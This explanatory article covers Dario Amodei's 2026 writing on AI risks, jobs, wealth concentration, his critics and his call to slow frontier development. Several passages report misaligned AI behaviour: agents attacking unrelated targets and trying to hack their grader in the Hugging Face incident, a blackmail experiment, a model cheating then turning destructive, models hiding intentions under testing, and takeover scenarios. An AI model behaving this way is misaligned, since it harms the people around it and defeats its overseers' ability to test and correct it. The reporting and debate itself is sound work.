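Amodei wants democracies to arm themselves with AI, but fears that their governments could turn it on their own people. In January he proposed that democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He finds fully autonomous weapons harder to judge, because they could help a democracy defend itself. His main fear about these weapons is that a handful of people could command an army of drones without needing anyone else to obey. He wants them treated with great caution, possibly with oversight by courts or legislatures.

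Amodei does not think existing law is enough, and he would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment. He writes that the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution, and that AI could now turn those recordings into a picture of each citizen's loyalties. In June he added more specific proposals, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and an end to the government's purchases of Americans' personal data for bulk analysis.

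Anthropic was soon in a dispute with the US Defense Department over such limits. In February 2026 the department insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Amodei had written about gaps in the law, so a promise to use Claude only lawfully could hardly have satisfied him.

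### Why he expects AI to take jobs

Amodei predicts that AI could disrupt half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, a forecast he first made in 2025. The essay uses both "displace" and "disrupted", so it is not entirely clear whether he means that workers would lose these jobs or that the jobs might only change.

Some critics accused Amodei of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. He agrees that it is a fallacy and uses farming to explain why. Better ploughs made farmers more productive. When machines took over 90% of a task, farmers could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Eventually machines did nearly everything and most farmers left the land, but they found work in factories and later in offices. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and only a few per cent do now.

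He would "bet pretty strongly" against AI following this pattern, for four reasons:

- **Speed.** AI is improving much faster than earlier technologies did, and people and labour markets adapt slowly.
- **Breadth.** Someone who loses a job in finance could once have moved to consulting or law, which need similar abilities. AI may affect all three at once, and may also be good at whatever new jobs appear.
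- **Ability.** AI seems to improve from the bottom of the ability ladder upwards. It may therefore hurt people of lower intellectual ability in every profession, and retraining cannot easily help them. He fears an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".
- **Filling gaps.** People usually keep the parts of a job that a machine does badly. AI companies look for those parts and train the next model to do them.

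Speed alone would make the transition painful without making it permanent. The lasting danger comes mainly from breadth, because farmers had somewhere to go.

Amodei also responds to people who expect slow adoption, physical work or a human touch to protect jobs. He accepts that many businesses will take years to adopt AI, but argues that startups could help them adopt it or replace them. Physical jobs may not be safe either, he argues, because powerful AI could speed up robotics. He is less certain about jobs that depend on a human touch, though he notes that some people already find AI easier to talk to than a therapist.

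### Can comparative advantage protect wages?

Economists have long used the principle of comparative advantage to argue that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each concentrates on what it does relatively well. This suggests that people will still have work even if AI surpasses them. Amodei thinks the principle may fail, or leave people with very low wages, if AI is thousands of times more productive than humans.

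Suppose, for example, that an AI system can write 6,000 reports or 6,000 letters in an hour, while a person can write one report or three letters. The person is relatively better at letters. By spending the hour on three letters, the person frees the AI system to write three more reports, whereas the person could have written only one. So it still makes sense to divide the work. But the AI system could have written those three letters in 1.8 seconds. If its time costs $60 an hour, the letters would cost 3 cents, and no employer would pay a person more than that for an hour's work. If explaining and checking the work costs more than 3 cents, the employer won't hire the person at all.

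The result depends heavily on the price of the AI system's time. Economists who expect comparative advantage to protect people point out that computing power is scarce, so valuable new uses for AI could make computing power expensive. If the system's time cost $60,000 an hour, the three letters would cost $30, and a person could earn up to $30 an hour writing them. Amodei does not calculate this price, but in a footnote about AI companies' revenue he imagines such a company selling labour for 20% of what humans cost. At that price, people doing the same work would face a severe pay cut, though they would still earn far more than 3 cents an hour.

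### What would test the forecast

The forecast period won't end for years, and in January Amodei thought AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. He also wrote that governments lacked detailed, frequently updated data on how firms and industries were adopting AI, which makes an early effect on jobs hard to measure.

A fall in hiring of young office workers could be the first sign of a larger effect, because employers can stop recruiting long before they dismiss anyone. But it could also come from higher interest rates or the end of a hiring boom, so it would not be enough to prove Amodei right. Falling employment across many kinds of entry-level office work, with few of the people affected finding similar jobs elsewhere, would be much stronger evidence.

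### What he would do about it

In January Amodei proposed five measures:

- Collect detailed data on job losses as they happen. Anthropic already publishes an Economic Index of how people use Claude, broken down by industry and task.
- Steer businesses towards using AI to do more with the same staff, and away from doing the same work with fewer people. He admits that the market will produce both.
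- Have employers move staff to new roles and, in the long term, perhaps keep paying them after they have stopped being economically useful.
- Revive philanthropy among the rich. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and its staff have pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company has promised to match.
- Have governments redistribute the gains through progressive taxes, either general or aimed at AI companies. He warns billionaires that if they do not support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

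Most of these measures slow or soften job losses. Amodei says they only buy time, because he expects AI to eventually be able to do everything, and retraining or careful adoption could not then restore the old demand for human work. He hopes that by then AI will help people redesign markets so that everyone benefits, but he does not say how.

The first four measures also depend heavily on companies and rich people choosing to help. In June Amodei said much more about government's role. He proposed wage insurance, which pays people the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. He also suggested training grants and better ways to match workers with employers. He was willing to accept some waste because he expected AI to raise productivity enough to pay for it.

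Wage insurance helps only people who can find another job. For a permanent fall in demand for labour, he proposed long-term income support for a large part of the workforce, possibly a universal basic income. Taxes on relevant companies or capital gains could pay for it. Another option was to give everyone an account holding investments. Even then, he wrote, people would need to find purpose without paid work, and policy could do little about that directly.

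### Concentrated wealth

Amodei also worries about who will hold power if the economy no longer needs most people. Governments have to listen to citizens partly because they depend on their work, and he fears that democracy may stop functioning without that leverage. A few very rich people could then control policy even if everyone else received a decent income.

Amodei compares today's fortunes with John D. Rockefeller's, which was about 2% of US economic output at the time. The equivalent in January was $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had about $700 billion. Amodei thinks AI companies and their suppliers could eventually earn $3 trillion a year and be worth $30 trillion, which would create personal fortunes in the trillions. Datacenters already account for much of American economic growth, and he thinks this gives technology companies and the government reasons not to challenge each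 other. He wants companies to argue for good policy regardless of who is in power, and points out that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in a year when it openly disagreed with the government.

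## How did safety researchers, commentators and officials respond?

The safety researchers who criticised the essay mostly shared Amodei's view that powerful AI is dangerous and that humanity may handle it badly. They objected to how he described people more worried than he was, and to how little he wanted done. Journalists focused more on what Anthropic stood to gain.

### Who is a doomer?

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with the essay's core message. In January he put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover at about 40%, meaning that AI systems would illegitimately end up with most of the power. He regarded a violent takeover that killed most people as a central case, though he thought many people might survive in other cases.

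Greenblatt thought a reasonable person could hold an estimate that high, and he disliked that Amodei treated such views as "doomerism". He granted that some people who think the risk is very high are sensationalist, but argued that some who think it is low are too, and that Amodei would not want anyone to judge his own position by those people.

The essay partly supports Greenblatt. Amodei writes that many people have thought soberly about AI risk for years. But he attributes the argument that AI will inevitably seek power to "many who adopt the doomerism I described above", and the only opposite view he considers is that a takeover can't happen. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 40% holds neither view. Amodei's own conclusion is compatible with that estimate, since he calls misalignment a real risk and gives no probability, but few readers would guess this because he also says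 "our odds are good".

Mowshowitz thought the essay was good in many respects, and it slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic. But he accused Amodei of false balance for placing himself between two extremes as if both were equally wrong. He also rejected Amodei's claim that alarmist language caused the backlash against AI safety. He instead blamed a coordinated effort by powerful business interests and people's habit of relaxing when a predicted disaster has not happened yet. He conceded that people worried about AI had made mistakes, including the 2023 open letter that called for a pause.

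Neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz offers much evidence about the backlash, and Amodei describes his account as an impression. In his final chapter, Amodei blames the money at stake for the resistance to even simple restraints, which fits Mowshowitz's explanation better than his own.

Both critics also found the term "autonomy risks" too mild. Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say "AI takeover" or "everyone dies", because soft wording makes the warning easier to dismiss for people who would rather not listen. Greenblatt worried that anyone skimming the essay would miss how many deaths Amodei had in mind. Several of Amodei's examples do end with AI exterminating humanity. But in his opening list of dangers, he asks only whether the country of geniuses might be hostile and "militarily dominate the world", so a hurried reader could easily miss the references to extinction.

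### What comes after the country of geniuses

Greenblatt's larger objection was that Amodei's analysis stops too early. Once AI systems do the research that improves AI, they might make many years' worth of progress in one year and produce systems far more capable than a Nobel laureate. Greenblatt doubted that present methods could control such systems. People might not understand what the systems were doing even after a long investigation, and so could not correct them. The systems would also probably be much better than today's models at pursuing long-term goals, which makes a wrong goal more dangerous. Tests on today's Claude would be weak evidence about them. As Greenblatt understood it, the companies' main hope was that AI would improve safety research just as quickly, and he saw several ways that could fail.

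Mowshowitz similarly thought that a country of geniuses would immediately start building better AI, so it was mostly a mistake to ask how a security adviser should manage such a country over several years.

Amodei did consider self-improvement, writing in January that AI might be able to build its successor without help in one or two years. But he used this to argue that powerful AI was near, and his discussion of the dangers assumed an imagined country that stayed at 50 million geniuses. One reader defended that choice, arguing that AI will reach something like the country of geniuses before it becomes far stronger. If people lose control at that stage, it hardly matters how they would have handled the next. This is a good reason to start with the country of geniuses, but it doesn't show that methods that work there will also work on stronger systems.

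The critics thought powerful AI was more dangerous than Amodei did, but they expected it later. Greenblatt gave it about a 25% chance of arriving within three years and 50% within eight. Mowshowitz gave it less than 10% by the end of 2027. Greenblatt also disputed Amodei's claim that, if the trend continued, AI would surpass people at essentially everything within a few years. He extended the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and found that it would be about five years before AI could do year-long software tasks with 80% reliability. Other fields were behind software. By September, AI was helping to build AI and progress had sped up sharply. This supports Amodei's view on timing, but it also makes Greenblatt's question about what comes next more urgent.

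Greenblatt thought the essay strongly implied that Anthropic had the problem under control and would be safe enough if it led the field by a small margin, and he disagreed. He put the chance of an AI takeover at around 20% if Anthropic led by three months, which he considered an optimistic scenario for the company. He thought a lead of two or three years, used well for safety work, would reduce the risk substantially, but he did not expect Anthropic to get one. These figures are his personal judgements and do not come from a model.

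One reader did not get the impression from the essay that a responsible leading company would be enough, since Amodei calls legislation "the only solution" and says rules for society worry him most. But the same reader conceded that Amodei seems to want laws mainly to make careless companies behave like Anthropic and to stop competition from eroding Anthropic's standards. This implies that Anthropic's current efforts would be roughly adequate if the company could sustain them, which the reader also doubted.

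### One goal or a hundred?

The sharpest dispute was over what pessimists believe. Amodei wrote that their argument depends on the hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and calculate the best way to reach it. He replied that real models have a wide range of humanlike motives.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, called it a common misconception that the danger depends on an AI having a single goal. Mowshowitz quotes its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said the number of goals is irrelevant. Writers on AI risk often use the example of a superintelligence that wants only paperclips because it is easy to follow. Suppose it also wants staples and giant clocks, and scores each possible future by adding up the paperclips, twice the staples and a thousand times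 the clocks. More metal, more energy and less human interference would help it make all three, so it would still have a reason to take control of the materials.

Yudkowsky's reply addresses only the word "single" in Amodei's sentence. Amodei also doubts that models choose their actions by calculating which will best serve their goals. A programming system might recognise that taking over the world would give it more computers to write software with, but still just write the software because training has shaped it to work that way. One reader defended Amodei along these lines and pointed out that people often ignore opportunities to gain power.

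Mowshowitz expects this protection to disappear as AI improves. He thinks current models are psychologically complex because they have limitations to work around, and that a sufficiently advanced system would act more like an ideal planner. He adds that an AI with moral principles could decide it was good to become more powerful. Other critics argue that competition would favour systems that seek power, since someone could always build one to outdo one that doesn't.

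Another reader thought it unfair to accuse Amodei of inventing a weak opponent. The reader argued that an AI with a hundred simple goals might still convert nearly everything it could reach into whatever it valued most, which would look monomaniacal from outside. In the reader's view, Amodei's mistake was to call this a hidden assumption when pessimists had argued for it openly.

The July attack on Hugging Face is some evidence of how current systems behave. In September Amodei described the OpenAI agents involved as "a fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. This resembles the pessimists' single-minded planner more than a loose collection of human motives. But it also fits Amodei's weaker claim from January, that some strange behaviour would be coherent, persistent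 and destructive. One incident cannot show which kind of mind a much stronger system would have.

### Who has to prove what?

Harlan Stewart, another critic from the AI safety movement, accused Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. Mowshowitz reports that Stewart compared the essay with what Anthropic had written in 2023. The company warned then that signs of a very dangerous situation might be "sudden and hard to spot", and concluded that it should always act as though it might be in one "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not". In January 2026 Amodei wrote that much more significant action by governments "will depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

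The two statements cover somewhat different subjects, since Anthropic was describing its own conduct in 2023 and Amodei was discussing laws that would bind everyone. He says in the essay that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept significant costs, but that forcing those costs on people who doubt the risk requires more than that.

Even so, Stewart identified a real problem. Amodei himself warns that a model may recognise a test and hide its intentions. If danger is hard to detect, a government that waits for clear signs of it may act too late.

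Stewart also complained that Amodei dismisses critics as too "theoretical" without naming them. The essay names Yann LeCun as someone who thinks AI would never turn on people, but it names nobody who holds the pessimistic view. This makes it hard for readers to check whether Amodei describes that view fairly. Stewart saw a further conflict between Amodei's prediction of superhuman AI within a few years and his faith in trial and error, which takes time.

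Greenblatt wanted Amodei to separate what a reasonable government should do from what he thought politicians would accept. Greenblatt suspected that Amodei would support very strong measures if the political will existed. The essay does mix the two. Amodei asks for limited rules partly because the danger is uncertain and partly because he expects opposition.

Some readers also questioned how Amodei handled his evidence. Critics had called Anthropic's blackmail experiment unrealistic, and he answered that ordinary training might contain similar traps. But Anthropic had designed that experiment to find out how finished models might behave when companies used them, so it matters whether the imaginary office resembles a real one. Amodei's answer works better for the experiment in which Claude cheated and then became destructive, because the researchers used real training environments.

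### What Anthropic had to gain

In Fortune, Kahn called the essay "as much a novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy and call to action. Many of the measures that make Claude safer also make it more reliable, and businesses pay for reliability. Amodei repeatedly mentions Claude's constitution, which sets Claude apart from its competitors. Kahn thought Amodei's idea of what humanity needs fits well with Anthropic's brand, but he did not think Amodei was insincere. He found the remedies, especially what Amodei asked of rich people and employers, more newsworthy than the warnings.

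Quartz was more critical, saying the essay "reads as a positioning statement". Amodei warns that the trillions of dollars at stake make AI hard to restrain, yet he is helping to lead the pursuit of that money. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejected the common accusation that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position, and saw him as someone unusually close to the technology who felt obliged to describe what was coming.

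Amodei's proposals support both readings, since a tax aimed at AI companies would cost Anthropic money, while disclosure laws would mostly require its competitors to do what it already did. One reader noticed that he never asks whether private companies should build powerful AI at all, or considers public ownership under democratic control. This is a serious omission because the essay lists AI companies among the actors who might seize power.

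Amodei's motives don't show whether the risks are real, but they are a good reason to want outsiders to check evidence from Anthropic's own laboratory.

Other critics doubted the danger itself. Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* reported the view that leaders like Amodei may exaggerate existential risks, particularly because AI seemed to be improving more slowly. After the progress made in 2026, critics can no longer rely on very capable AI being far away, though they can still argue that it will be easy to control.

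The US government clashed with Anthropic several times around then, but neither Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture nor the Defense Department's dispute over the use of Claude was a response to the essay. The dispute did show that opposing the government could be damaging. Greenblatt had anticipated this in January, when he praised Amodei's courage in demanding limits on how democracies use AI.

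### Could anyone slow down?

Greenblatt rejected Amodei's January claim that nobody could enforce an agreement to stop or substantially slow AI. He thought the United States and China could verify and enforce a deal to slow down. However, he thought the most useful deals would probably be much harder to enforce than the easiest arms control treaties. One option was for each side to destroy a large fraction of its computing power. He did not expect enough political will for this, but thought a reasonable US government would pursue it strongly.

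Another reader accused Amodei of doomerism about international cooperation. Amodei tells pessimists not to be so certain about how AI will behave, but he is confident that countries cannot cooperate, which may be just as hard to predict.

The same reader estimated how long a freeze on computing power might delay a dangerous AI system. Suppose that each year developers use 4.5 times as much computing power for their largest models, and better algorithms make that power three times as effective, so effective computing power grows 13.5-fold. A dangerous system five years away at that rate would be almost twelve years away if only the algorithms improved. But AI systems that do research may improve algorithms much faster, which would shorten the delay. Someone else expected developers to find ways to hide their training, and doubted that a slowdown would last more than five to ten years.

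Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, later co-wrote "AI 2040", a plan for delaying superintelligence. In the plan, according to Lawfare, the United States and China are so open about their AI research that neither feels it has to race.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Mowshowitz had complained in January that Amodei did not even discuss building the capacity to slow down later. Anthropic took up that idea in June. Semafor reported that the company had called for a slowdown, but quoted it as saying only that it would be good to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. In July Amodei and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI if that ever became necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

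On 12 September Amodei said that it had become necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on the industry to improve AI's capabilities more slowly, so that work on safety could keep up. Companies would continue to train models, but would take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
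- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

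The embedded evaluators were the only measure Anthropic committed to regardless of what its competitors did. The evaluators would help verify a slowdown but would not cause one. The limits on progress depend on other companies and governments.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI progress had accelerated since the summer as AI helped to build its successors, and it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the technology. Second, the attack on Hugging Face alarmed him. The damage was small, but he feared that in six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

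Amodei had predicted the first of his reasons for slowing down. In January he wrote that AI was already speeding up its own development and would do so rapidly in the coming months. In a September interview reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he called that exponential growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down". He waited until the acceleration arrived before asking the industry to slow down, which is the kind of delay Stewart had objected to. The Hugging Face attack, however, was new evidence, and much closer to the concrete danger he had said would justify stronger action.

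Amodei thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used them to make AI safer. He also thought a coordinated slowdown could preserve the American lead. He moved towards Greenblatt's position by proposing to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, but he still opposed a pause.

Amodei's call for a slowdown came a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also told his staff that the company was open to slowing down. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that news of Altman's remarks emerged hours before Amodei's essay.
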